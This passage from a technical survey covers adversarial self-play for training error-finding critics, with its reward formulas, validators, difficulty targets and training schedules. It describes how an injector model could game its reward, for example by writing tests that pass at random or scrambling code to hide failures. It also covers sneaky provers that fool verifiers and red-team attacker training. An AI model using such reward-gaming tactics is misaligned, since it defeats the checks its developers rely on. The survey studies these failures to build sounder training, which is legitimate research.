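Pu and colleagues found that relaxing their strict filter never improved accuracy, although late in training fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the data, even with no leak.

How much validator error training can tolerate depends on whether the players can respond to it. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which training with a verifier that gave up to 15% wrong labels recovered most of the performance achieved with a perfect one. That study used a fixed set of tasks, but in a game, the player that writes the tasks can shift toward those the validator gets wrong. In an extreme case, *RLAC* replaced its validator's verdicts on biographies with random ones. The writer's FactScore, the share of its stated facts that Wikipedia supports, was then 0.607, compared with 0.619 for the untrained model and 0.817 after training with the real validator.

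### Errors that nothing could reveal

A real error can still be useless for training if the critic has no way to find it. Suppose a document gives a hospital's patient count as 412, the injector changes it to 421, and nothing else in the critic's input mentions the number. The critic can't detect the error, however carefully it reads. This is less of a risk in mathematics than in code. SPC's critic receives the full math problem and can in principle recalculate every step, whereas the correct behavior of code may depend on a specification that a critic never sees.

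Under the rewards in SPC and APRM, an unfindable error is ideal for the injector because it passes validation and almost always gets past the critic. The critic can catch it only by flagging text that looks fine. If such errors outnumber the correct examples that look the same, flagging all text of this kind increases the critic's reward. The false alarm rate then rises, as it does with harmless changes.

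SSR penalizes bugs that the solver never repairs, which rules out the simplest version of this strategy. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe how a sufficiently capable injector could get around the penalty by writing a test that passes at random, with whatever probability earns the highest reward. The solver would then succeed at that rate no matter how skilled it was, and would learn nothing. If the developers required tests to give the same result every time, the injector could derive the random number from the text of the program, so that each attempted repair would get a fixed but arbitrary outcome. If they stopped it from altering the tests, it could put the random failure into the program and scramble the rest of the code until the solver couldn't find it.

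These strategies are theoretical. Wei and colleagues did not observe them and suggest that even a very intelligent model might not discover them if it did not know about the game it was playing. Unstable programs, a milder form of the problem, did appear during training in Pu and colleagues' experiment, but they showed no sign of such careful design. Repeating each test several times would catch the simplest version, but Wei and colleagues see no obvious way to prevent the version with scrambled code as long as the injector can write arbitrary programs.

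One safeguard is to require evidence that an inserted flaw can be found. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark of bugs inserted into real software projects, keeps a bug only if it comes with a *witness* that exposes the faulty behavior. The inserted bugs were also hard to distinguish from historical ones in blind comparisons. A witness proves that a bug has visible consequences, but the critic may still be unable to find the bug from the code alone. Coding agents also struggled to construct witnesses as the surrounding code grew.

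Conversely, an error can be invisible in one kind of evidence and obvious in another. *BuggyMLE* (2026) inserts defects into machine-learning projects. One defect added random noise to the final predictions but did not affect the validation scores. The untrained model kept chasing small changes in those scores, while an agent trained on such tasks read the submission code and removed the noise within 12 turns. A developer who judged this defect unfindable from the scores alone would have discarded a good training example.

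A stronger model can help tell a hard error from an impossible one. In the software game run by Liang and colleagues, a teacher model attempts the same repairs as the student. On one project, training the injector produced a bug that the student fixed in two of four attempts and the teacher in all four, so the student's failures reflected its own limits. Similarly, a critic's missed errors could be given to a stronger critic. The stronger critic should receive the same input, without the original text, because any competent model can spot a changed number when it sees both versions. If the stronger critic also misses an error, that proves little, because the error may be very hard rather than impossible.

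### One trick, made harder or easier

Even when every error is real and findable, the injector may settle on a single type of error. Wei and colleagues call this the *tunnel-vision* challenger, another theoretical strategy. For example, if the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the injector can keep the success rate at its target by lengthening the numbers as the solver improves. An injector could also chain several moderately hard tasks and adjust the length of the chain. In a critic game, it might put the same arithmetic slip in longer and longer sums. The win rate would look balanced, but the critic would learn almost nothing about other kinds of error.

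In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the immediate danger at the model's level of ability was an injector that did too little. When they simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Training on these bugs gave the worst results of the three methods they compared. Asking the model to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best results came from alternating between removing code and undoing changes from the project's history, which reintroduces some bugs that developers once fixed.

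This helps explain why SSR sets a minimum number of altered files, to prevent trivial bugs, while APRM sets a maximum edit distance, to stop the injector from replacing a step with something unrelated. A small edit also makes it easier to know where the error is. But a tight limit excludes errors that need more rewriting, such as a misguided approach to the whole problem. One of the late errors that Juneja and colleagues print takes an unweighted average of two probabilities that needed weighting. It shares so little text with the correct step beside it that it seems to break their own limit.

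Another remedy is to reward variety. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains one role to write optimization problems for another to solve. It shows the writer different reference problems each time, to make it less likely to repeat one structure, and bases part of the reward on a problem's structure. The target structure comes from problems that are currently moderately difficult for the solver, so making problems bigger earns the writer little extra reward. Replacing this reward with a yes-or-no version worsened performance.

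Varied flaws can still be unrealistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to insert bugs into Python functions and to repair them. Only unit tests checked whether a bug was valid, and an invalid bug scored −1. The inserted bugs became harder, as intended, and the model got better at fixing them, but its repair rate on human-written bugs rose early in training and then declined. The inserted bugs were valid and solvable, but increasingly unlike those a programmer would write.

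Choi and colleagues responded by grounding the game in 900 real examples, including bugs by human annotators and mistakes that language models made while trying to write correct code. They rewarded the injector for edits that resembled these examples and mixed some of the examples into the repair training:

| Training | Average repair rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Standard self-play | 29.1% |
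| With real bugs mixed in | 29.5% |
| With a reward for resemblance | 30.9% |
| With both | 36.1% |

Neither change did much alone, but together they added seven points. As few as 50 reference bugs brought some improvement. Using only human bugs as examples gave the best results on human bugs, while the full mixture gave the best average.

This evidence concerns repair, but the method would transfer easily to critics. Human-annotated solutions contain thousands of natural errors that could serve as references. SPC already prepares its injector with such errors, but the game's rewards don't keep the injector close to them afterward. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend grounding the injector in large and diverse real data, and stopping before it strays far from the strategy in its instructions. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can serve the same purpose.

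### When there is no ground truth

All of these validators depend on something outside the game, such as a known answer, a reference step, a test suite or an encyclopedia. Many tasks where people want a critic have no such reference. If an injector softens a claim or reorders an argument in a policy memo, there may be no fact that settles whether the memo got worse.

Another model could judge whether inserted flaws are real and findable. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a judge model's scores instead of correct answers. One role writes tasks, another answers them, and the judge scores the answers. A task with a lower average score is assumed to be harder, so the task writer gets a larger reward for difficulty. But the average is also low when the judge underrates good answers, so the judge's mistakes can increase the writer's reward. An injector could be rewarded for a judge's mistakes in the same way,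 and by the earlier calculation, those mistakes would come to account for most of its reward as the critic improved.

A majority vote among several judges doesn't remove the problem if they share blind spots. Their agreement is useful evidence only when something else keeps them accurate. In Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs, solvers rewarded for agreeing ended up agreeing almost completely while getting nearly every answer wrong.

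In an injector game, work counts as correct until the injector alters it. But open-ended writing may already contain a flaw, and a critic that finds it will be penalized for a false alarm.

Even in mathematics, it can be unclear whether a step is wrong. Juneja and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the value of (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. A solver canceled the common factor and got 5. The researchers count this as an error because the cancellation divides by zero, and they report that APRM's critic flagged it while a competing critic accepted it. But 5 is the limit of the expression as x approaches 1, and they also call it the correct final answer. Whether the step is wrong depends on how the question was meant, and a test like SPC's, which checks only final answers, would probably accept it.

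In such cases, a developer can have people review the disputed changes, starting with the injector's wins, and leave out any the reviewers disagree on. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes some of the subtlest errors from the critic's training.

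## Choosing how hard the inserted errors should be

A validator can establish that an inserted change is an error, but not that it is useful for training. The critic learns little from errors it always catches or always misses. Developers can reward the injector for errors between these extremes, or they can filter out errors whose difficulty falls outside a chosen range. The *target difficulty* is the detection rate at which the injector's reward is highest. Most of the evidence comes from games where the second player repairs or answers instead of judging. In those games, the equivalent of the detection rate is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

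### Rewards for winning alone

SPC's injector earns +1 when the critic misses an error and −1 when the critic catches it. If the critic catches an error with probability p, the injector's average reward for that error is 1 − 2p. This is highest at p = 0, so the reward pushes the injector toward errors that the critic never catches. The game stays balanced only while the injector can't reliably produce such errors. SPC's injector was far from doing so, since it won at most 32.5% of contests.

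In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this type with one model in two roles. The challenger writes instructions, the solver follows them, and the challenger's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. Some runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one scoring model, for example, the solver began answering most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped. They added a score for the quality of the exchange to both roles' rewards, and found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The problem doesn't always appear. In their main comparison, which used a different scoring model, the win rate against the untrained model was 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it.

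To favor errors of intermediate difficulty, the developer needs to base the injector's reward on at least two critiques of the same error. With only one critique, the average reward is a linear function of p, the probability that the critic catches the error. It is therefore highest when the critic always catches the error or when it never does, and changing the size of the rewards for a catch and a miss can't move the maximum between those extremes.

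### A reward that peaks in between

SSR's injector earns a reward based on typically eight repair attempts. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, Wei and colleagues set the reward at

- −1 if the bug fails validation
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

with α = 0.8. A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it repairs seven times earns −0.575. The reward keeps rising as repairs become rarer, then drops to −0.8 if there are none.

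The injector can influence only the underlying probability of a repair, p, while s also depends on chance. A very hard bug is risky because all G attempts may fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^G. To find the best p, start from the third line of the reward. It already gives −α at s = 1, so it needs correcting only at s = 0, where it gives 1 instead of −α and is therefore too high by 1 + α. Since s averages p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

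R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)^G

The slope of this curve is zero where G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so the peak is at

p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))

This gives a target solve rate of about 0.37 for four attempts, 0.26 for eight and 0.17 for 16. Wei and colleagues read "around 0.2" off a plot for eight attempts. The discrepancy matters little because the curve is flat near its top:

| Chance of repair, p | Injector's average reward, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 8 |
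|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.28 | 33.7% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 57.0% |
| 20% | 0.34 | 83.2% |
| 26% | 0.37 | 91.0% |
| 50% | 0.09 | 99.2% |
| 75% | −0.35 | 90.0% |
| 90% | −0.62 | 57.0% |

With this reward and eight critiques per error, a fully successful injector in a critic game would therefore win about 74% of contests, rather than the 50% at which the critic has the most mixed groups. A developer who saw the win rate settle at 74% might conclude that the injector had become too strong, when it had only reached its target. The critic would lose little, because 91% of its groups would still be mixed.

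The target also depends on the number of attempts, so doubling the group from eight to 16 to get more mixed groups lowers the injector's target from 26% to 17%. α doesn't affect the target, because 1 + α multiplies both terms that depend on p, but it determines how much difficulty matters relative to validity. With α = 0.8 and eight attempts, the rewards for valid bugs span almost 1.6 points, while the gap between the worst valid bug and an invalid one is only 0.2.

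SSR adapted this reward from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded a model for writing programming puzzles that it then tried to solve. A valid puzzle earns 1 − s, or 0 if the attempts all succeed or all fail. Multiplying that by 1 + α and subtracting α gives exactly SSR's reward for valid tasks, so the two have the same target for the same number of attempts. But in Absolute Zero, a badly formed puzzle scores −1, one point below a valid but useless one. Relative to the range of rewards for valid tasks, this gap is about nine times as large as SSR's.

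A developer can also choose the target directly. Wei and colleagues analyze a reward of the form s^a(1 − s)^b, which peaks near s = a/(a + b). The peak gets closer to that value as the number of attempts grows. Setting a = b puts the target at 50%, while a = 1 and b = 3 put it near 25%.

### Aiming for 50%

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, aimed for the midpoint. They trained two separate copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematical questions and a solver that answers them, without any existing questions or answers. The main part of the challenger's reward is

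1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

where p̂ is the share of the solver's ten answers that match its most common answer. This rises in a straight line from 0 at either extreme to 1 at 50%. A second term penalizes questions that resemble others in the same batch.

Huang and colleagues justify the midpoint by the variance of the solver's reward, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. This variance is greatest at 50%. They cite a result that it sets a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and the best one, but the distance itself need not peak where the lower bound does. A solver that succeeds one time in ten has more room to improve than one that succeeds half the time, provided it can learn from its rare successes. The variance also falls slowly away from 50%, and at SSR's target of 26% it is still 77% of its maximum.

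Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared the two shapes directly by replacing Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at 50% and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and they concluded that R-Zero's gains must come from its other components. They used small coding models (3 and 7 billion parameters). They do not report repeated runs of this comparison, so the drop could be noise. Still, the result does not support choosing 50% as a target over a lower rate.

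R-Zero uses its agreement score as a substitute for an answer key. An injector game doesn't need this substitute because the developer knows the right verdict. The score would also work poorly for a critic with only two possible verdicts, because the more common verdict always has at least half the votes.

### Discarding errors outside a range

R-Zero controls difficulty a second time before the solver trains. In each iteration the challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions, the solver answers each ten times, and the system keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match the most common one. The solver therefore has to generate 80,000 answers before its training begins, and *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) also points out this computational overhead. SSR avoids the extra answers by measuring a bug's difficulty from the same attempts that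 train the solver.

Huang and colleagues tested the filter by removing it:

| Version of R-Zero | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without the filter | 47.4 | 26.7 |
| Without the penalty for similar questions | 45.8 | 28.7 |

The filter clearly helped, but perhaps not by controlling difficulty. When few of the solver's answers agree, the question is often ambiguous or the most common answer is wrong, so the filter also removes bad data. An injector game with a sound validator has less bad data to remove and might gain less from the filter. In mathematics, the penalty for similar questions made a bigger difference than the filter.

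A filter also has to fit the injector's reward. R-Zero's range would admit about 89% of tasks with a true success rate of 50%, but only about half of those at 26% and 7% at 10%. Combined with SSR's reward, it would discard half of the bugs that earn the injector the highest reward.

A success rate in the right range also doesn't guarantee that the tasks remain worth learning from. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter solver reached its best mathematics score, 49.1, after three iterations and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Over the four iterations, the share of questions whose label, the most common answer, was right fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. Wrong labels may not fully explain the drop in scores, because the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also have reduced diversity or amplified the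 model's biases.

### How much the target matters

Wei and colleagues tested whether SSR needed a difficulty target. They replaced the injector's reward with one that gave +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, regardless of how often the solver repaired the bug. The original reward had only a slight advantage, which they call "largely negligible".

They suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal, because the injector has to learn what makes a bug hard from a single number that also varies by chance. With eight repair attempts per bug, a bug with a 25% chance of repair on each attempt gets an average reward 0.28 higher than one with a 50% chance. But the reward for a single 25% bug has a standard deviation of 0.45, and one time in ten it is the minimum of −0.8 because every repair happens to fail. The injector would need many such comparisons to learn which kind of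 bug is better.

Wei and colleagues also point out that real training problems vary in difficulty. In their view, problems that are too easy or too hard waste computation but do no harm. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since the standard error on one of their two benchmarks is typically around two points.

Other experiments gave similar results. In Absolute Zero, when Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve puzzles and not to write them, its overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the puzzle writer earlier puzzles, which were meant to encourage variety. In R-Zero, training the challenger raised the mathematics average by 4.9 points on one model and by 1.5 to 1.8 points on three others, compared with an untrained challenger. This is better evidence for training the challenger, but the challenger's reward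 also discouraged repetition, so the gain can't be credited to the difficulty target alone.

SSR uses one model for both roles, so the injector changes as the solver learns, even if its reward doesn't depend on difficulty. The injector's instructions to remove substantial pieces of code also make many bugs hard from the start. SSR therefore doesn't show that a separate injector can do without feedback from the critic. If a separate injector earned the same reward for every valid error, it would have no incentive to make errors subtle and could settle on blatant ones that are easy to produce. The experiments suggest that variety in the tasks matters more than the exact shape of the reward, but none of them tests this in a game between a separate injector and critic.

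The choice of shape also makes no difference until the injector is fairly strong. SPC's critic caught between 67% and 88% of valid errors, depending on the pairing. From that starting point, a reward for winning, a reward that peaks at a 50% catch rate and one that peaks at 26% would all favor harder errors. They begin to favor different difficulties only when the injector wins about half its contests.

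### When the critic can catch errors by guessing

SSR's penalty for bugs that the solver never repairs works because a random code change will almost never make all the tests pass. A critic that gives only a verdict can succeed by luck much more often. If it flags 40% of correct steps, it may also flag about 40% of the errors it can't detect, because they look like correct steps to it. Most of its groups will then contain both catches and misses, but only by chance.

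Under SSR's reward with eight critiques, an error that the critic catches 40% of the time earns the injector 0.25 on average, about two-thirds of the maximum. A reward that peaks at 50% would favor such an error even more. So a peaked reward can encourage impossible errors if the critic often raises false alarms, even though it seems to rule them out. This is a realistic risk, since SPC's critic had a false alarm rate of 40.6% on one set of human-annotated solutions after its first round.

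A developer could measure difficulty by how much more often the critic flags the altered step than the original one. An error that it flags 60% of the time is informative if it flags the original 10% of the time, but not if it flags both equally often. The comparison requires extra critiques of the original step, although these can also serve as training examples of correct work. Requiring the critique to identify the altered words would also make the critic much less likely to catch the error by luck. The experiments on target difficulty described here used neither approach.

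### Using a teacher to choose among failures

Peaked rewards and filters steer training away from tasks on which every attempt fails, but an injector can produce mostly such tasks. Of the 63 groups that Liang and colleagues examined for SWE-growth, 47 contained only failures.

The system's teacher, a second model that stays fixed during training, solved 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts, and nine at least twice. Liang and colleagues then trained the student briefly on successful repairs by the teacher. They retested five bugs that the student had always failed to fix. It now solved three of them in some attempts but not others, which made those three usable for reinforcement learning.

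SWE-growth turns this into a rule for sorting bugs:

1. If the student fails all its attempts and the teacher succeeds in at least half, the student learns by imitating the teacher's successful repairs.
2. After that training, the student attempts the bugs again. If it now has both successes and failures, and the teacher has a higher success rate, the bug goes into reinforcement learning.
3. A valid bug earns the injector a reward of 1 if it qualifies for either use and 0 otherwise. Invalid bugs can incur a penalty of up to 1.

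This rule does not favor any particular solve rate. The injector gets the same reward whether the student repairs a bug in one of four attempts or in three, as long as the teacher does better. Training with this reward made the bugs easier overall. The share of bugs that the student repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, although the injector gets no reward for those bugs. The teacher outperformed the student on all nine mixed bugs from the trained injector, compared with six of ten from the untrained one.

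Liang and colleagues compared the full system with two versions of self-play that had roughly the same budget. One was their own implementation of SSR, and the other added the teacher's demonstrations but kept SSR's injector reward and did not use the teacher to choose bugs for reinforcement learning. SWE-bench Pro tests repairs to real software, while TerminalBench tests tasks in a command-line environment that played no part in training:

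| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

They also changed only the choice of mixed bugs for reinforcement learning, starting each version from the same model within a round. The scores are for SWE-bench Pro:

| Mixed bugs used | Round 1 | Round 2 |
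|---|---|---|
| Those on which the teacher does better | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| All of them | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| A random selection of the same size as the first row | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| Those on which the student does better | 28.1% | 29.8% |

The teacher's advantage on a bug appears to provide information that the student's success rate doesn't. If a generally stronger model repairs a bug less often than the student does, perhaps the bug rewards lucky guesses or quirks of the tests. But using every mixed bug worked nearly as well as selecting among them, so a developer without a teacher might not lose much at this step.

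These differences come from very little training. In the first round, reinforcement learning used nine mixed groups and made nine updates. Liang and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, which measures variation between evaluations but not between training runs. They acknowledge that with four attempts per bug, one lucky or unlucky attempt can change whether a bug qualifies.

A bug's difficulty also changes quickly as the student learns. Liang and colleagues compared bugs selected before imitation training with a fresh selection made afterward. The old selection included only 58.1% of the bugs that qualified after training, and 15.1% of its bugs no longer qualified. The first-round score on SWE-bench Pro was 28.7% with the old selection and 30.2% with the fresh one. Imitation alone scored higher than reinforcement alone in the first round (29.1% to 28.5%), but reinforcement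 scored higher in the second (31.4% to 30.4%), when both started from a model that had already had a full round of training.

To apply the rule to critics, a developer would use a second critic as the teacher. The developer would have to check how often the teacher flags unaltered work as well as its detection rate, because a critic that flagged everything would seem to find every error that the student misses.

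### Letting the critic write its own demonstrations

Demonstrations can also come from sources other than a stronger model. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* describes GASP, a method in which one model corrupts a passage in its own correct reasoning and then tries to reach the right answer from the corrupted version. The corrupting role is rewarded simply for causing failure, so its target is a recovery rate of zero. The recovering role fails almost every time at first, so its groups of attempts rarely contain a success to learn from.

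GASP deals with this by giving the model both the clean and corrupted passages when it writes the demonstration, which is a short repair. The model then trains to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone. Reinforcement learning continues alongside this imitation and becomes more useful as successful recoveries become common enough to appear in the groups.

The researchers also selected the underlying problems by success rate, but for a different purpose. They kept a problem only if the model solved it in all four attempts before any corruption, so that a later failure would probably be due to the corruption and not to the problem itself. A critic game could similarly insert errors only into steps that the critic reliably accepts, which would make a later flag more likely to reflect the error.

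For Qwen3-8B, the largest model they trained, the results were:

| Training | Recovers from a corrupted passage | Finds and explains the first error in a solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial game alone | 44.4% | 26.9% |
| Game with repairs written by GPT-5 | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| Game with the model's own repairs | 98.7% | 95.1% |

The task in the last column is close to a critic's job, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on how to learn from repeated failure. Both tests used grade-school math problems that the model could already solve reliably. The scores are weaker evidence of whether it could find errors in work beyond its own ability, where a critic would be most valuable.

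Repairs by GPT-5, a stronger model, helped less. The researchers argue that imitating a repair helps more when the model already assigns it a higher probability, and GPT-5's repairs were less likely under the smaller model. Learning from them also changed the model's internal representations more and reduced its accuracy more on an unrelated test of factual questions. SWE-growth gives some evidence that the strongest teacher isn't necessarily the best. A teacher that solved 51.2% of SWE-bench Pro produced a student that scored 31.1%, while a teacher that solved 38.5% produced one that scored 31.7%, though a gap that small could be chance.

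The method would be easy to adapt to an injector game. The critic could write a critique while seeing the original step, then learn to produce the same critique without it. But the critique may depend on information that the critic won't normally have. With an unfindable error, such as the altered patient count, imitating a critique that supplies the right number would train the critic to invent corrections. A second model that sees only the altered work could check each critique's reasoning, and the critic would imitate only the critiques that pass.

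## Setting how fast each side learns

The injector is trained to produce errors of a target difficulty, but the critic keeps changing during that training. If the critic improves faster than the injector, errors that were suitably hard a hundred steps ago are now easy. Developers can control the relative pace with the *update ratio*, the number of training steps one model takes for each step of the other, or with separate learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. They can also make one model larger, reset either model to its starting weights between rounds, or penalize it for drifting away from those weights.

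### Why image generators needed a strong discriminator

The original training procedure for generative adversarial networks allowed several discriminator steps per generator step, although Goodfellow and colleagues used one in their experiments. In 2017, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Wasserstein networks with a default of five. The same year, Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed the two time-scale update rule, which gives the two networks separate learning rates. Their convergence proof relies on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to adapt almost fully at every stage.

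A Wasserstein discriminator estimates a distance between real and generated data, and its signal to the generator doesn't fade as the discriminator learns to distinguish the two. Training the discriminator more makes the estimate more accurate, which shows the generator better how to improve, even while its samples are still poor.

With win-or-lose rewards, a stronger critic only makes the injector lose more often, so copying the five-to-one ratio would cause the stall sooner. The ratio makes more sense if the injector's reward uses the critic's probability instead of its verdict.

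### Pacing in the first prover-verifier games

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained a prover that argues for one fixed answer, whether or not it is true, against a weaker verifier that tries to answer correctly. They used two toy tasks. In the first, the prover sees a single bit and sends one of 16 symbols, and the verifier guesses the bit from that symbol. In the second, the verifier must name the color of a plus sign in a small image, but it can look at only part of the image and relies on the prover to tell it where to look.

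One paper recommends updating the verifier several times for each prover update, then updating the prover more often once the verifier's accuracy passes a chosen level, such as 90%. It reports that these heuristics made training faster and more consistent but weren't essential.

The best ratio depended on the task. For the symbols, they tried between one and 50 verifier steps per prover step and settled on five. For the images, one step each worked just as well and was faster. In the image task, they also added a prover step whenever the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive steps of the game, up to 15 prover steps per verifier step. The Wasserstein default instead gives the critic more steps.

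The advice to favor the verifier doesn't transfer well to critics. Favoring the verifier helped mostly by keeping it from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. A critic can't ignore the injector's text, because that text is what it has to judge. The prover also learned through the verifier, with a non-saturating loss like the one used for generators, so losing badly didn't weaken its training signal. The more general idea of giving extra training to whichever side has fallen behind should carry over.

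Anil and colleagues also proved that training converges to a reliable verifier in a simplified version of the symbol task, assuming the verifier learns much faster than the prover. The result depends on the prover treating the current verifier as fixed. If the prover instead anticipates how the verifier will adapt, it does best by sending uninformative messages. An injector that anticipated how the critic would adapt would presumably favor errors that look exactly like correct work. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the opponent as fixed during each update, so a fast critic doesn't by itself create this incentive.

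### A simple controller

The rule for the image task only adds prover steps. In an injector game, extra steps might carry the injector past the critic, so a controller needs a lower bound on the detection rate as well as an upper one:

```
lead = 0      # above 0: extra injector steps; below 0: extra critic steps
d = 0.70      # smoothed detection rate

repeat:
    train critic for 5 + max(0, -lead) steps, with injector frozen
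    train injector for 5 + max(0, lead) steps, with critic frozen
    r = detection rate on 200 new valid errors
    d = 0.5 * d + 0.5 * r
    if d > 0.85:    lead = min(lead + 1, 10)
    elif d < 0.55:  lead = max(lead - 1, -10)
    else:           move lead one step toward 0
```

The five-step turns match those in APRM, and the cap of 15 steps comes from the image task. The bounds are only a starting point, since none of the critic systems described here used such a controller. The bounds should also include the injector's target difficulty. With SSR's reward and eight critiques per error, the target detection rate is about 26%, so this controller would hold the injector back even when it produces errors of the difficulty its reward favors.

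Measurements of the detection rate are noisy. If the true rate is 70%, a sample of 200 errors has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which the averaging in the controller reduces to about 1.9. Larger samples take a lot of compute. When a quarter of the injector's changes pass validation, as in SPC's early rounds, collecting even 200 valid errors takes about 800 attempts.

Heavier averaging reduces the noise further but adds delay. Suppose the injector discovers a new kind of error and the true detection rate suddenly drops from 90% to 50%. The smoothed rate described above would drop under the lower bound after four turns. If each new measurement counted for 20% instead of 50%, the standard error would be 1.1 points, but the controller would take ten turns to start helping the critic.

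*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* decides when to end a round of training using a much slower average, which gives each new step a weight of 2%. This reduces independent noise to about a tenth of its original size, but the average then reflects scores that are typically 49 steps old. That delay may be acceptable for a decision made once per round, but it is too long for a controller that reacts every few steps.

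Delay can also cause oscillation. By the time the smoothed rate crosses a bound, the side that was behind may already have caught up, and the extra steps then push it too far ahead. The controller then overcorrects in the other direction. Smaller adjustments, a wider gap between the bounds, and moving `lead` toward zero while the rate is within the bounds all dampen this. But if `lead` keeps moving back toward zero and the critic naturally learns faster, the detection rate will hover near the upper bound.

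The detection rate also rises when a critic starts flagging everything. The controller would respond by training the injector more, even though the critic needs more practice on correct work. A developer should therefore track the false alarm rate too, and suspend the adjustments while that rate is rising.

More steps won't help a player when nearly all its groups provide no learning signal, and they could do harm. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a weak, noisy signal can move the weights almost as far as a strong one. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, guards against this by skipping an attacker's update when fewer than 64 of its attempts have a nonzero advantage.

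A developer can adjust learning rates instead of step counts. This requires no extra attempts, but higher learning rates amplify the noise in each batch. Multiplying one player's rewards by a constant is a poor substitute, because Adam largely cancels the change, as does GRPO when it divides by the spread of rewards.

### Rounds and resets

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier for a fixed amount, then freeze it and train the prover, a single model that plays a helpful role and a sneaky one. Prover training stops when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as highly with the verifier as the helpful role's correct ones. The prover therefore trains longer against a more robust verifier. In later rounds, the sneaky role needed more steps to catch up.

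This works partly because the verifier gives a numerical score. The sneaky role gets a larger reward the further its wrong solution scores above the batch average, so it can improve while the verifier still ranks its solutions below correct ones. An injector with win-or-lose rewards might learn nothing in a round of the same length.

Long rounds have another disadvantage. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. When the two roles write in recognizably different styles, the verifier can sort their solutions by style without checking the mathematics, and the team suspects such solutions do little to make it more robust. An injector that trains for too long against a frozen critic might also develop a telltale style, which is a reason to keep turns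 short, at least early in training.

Both models return to their starting weights at the beginning of every round. Only the verifier's training data carries over, as a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A reset removes flaws that developed in training, such as overfitting to the latest opponent, but the model also has to relearn everything useful.

In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also retrain every role from its initial model on data accumulated over the rounds. In their game, a prover solves a problem and then receives feedback that either points out a real mistake or invents one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 49.4% to 49.0% after one round, then rose to 51.7% after two. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from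 55.4% to 57.6%, then fell to 56.1%.

SPC's more successful second round likewise trained the initial critic on both rounds of data. These results show that resets can work, but they don't separate the effect of resetting from the effect of accumulating data. A direct test would be to train two critics on the same data, one from its starting weights and the other from its latest weights.

A round that ends only when one side catches up may never finish. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* includes a 2026 reproduction of Kirchner and colleagues' game. In the fourth round, the sneaky prover trained for eight epochs (full passes through the training problems) without matching the helpful prover's score, and the researchers stopped the run. This could mean that the verifier had become robust, which is the goal, or that the sneaky prover had stopped learning, and the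 stopping rule doesn't distinguish between them.

The reproduction differed from the original in several ways that might explain the stall. Its verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and its prover had seven billion, so the verifier was much larger relative to the prover than the verifiers that had worked best before. The sneaky prover was trained through a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added weights, which may have limited how much it could change. The researchers' own version of the game, which gives the sneaky role another model's solution to work from, ran for all eight planned rounds.

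### Short turns and head starts

In APRM, Juneja and colleagues use much shorter turns, updating one player for five steps while the other stays frozen, then switching. Both players use the same learning rate, and the critic also trains on errors from past versions of the injector.

Experiments in red-teaming, where an attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a defender, provide a direct comparison of turn lengths. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, normally switch sides every ten steps and train the attacker alone before the game begins. They changed each choice separately and ran every version three times. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the final defender on three benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs:

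| Schedule | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
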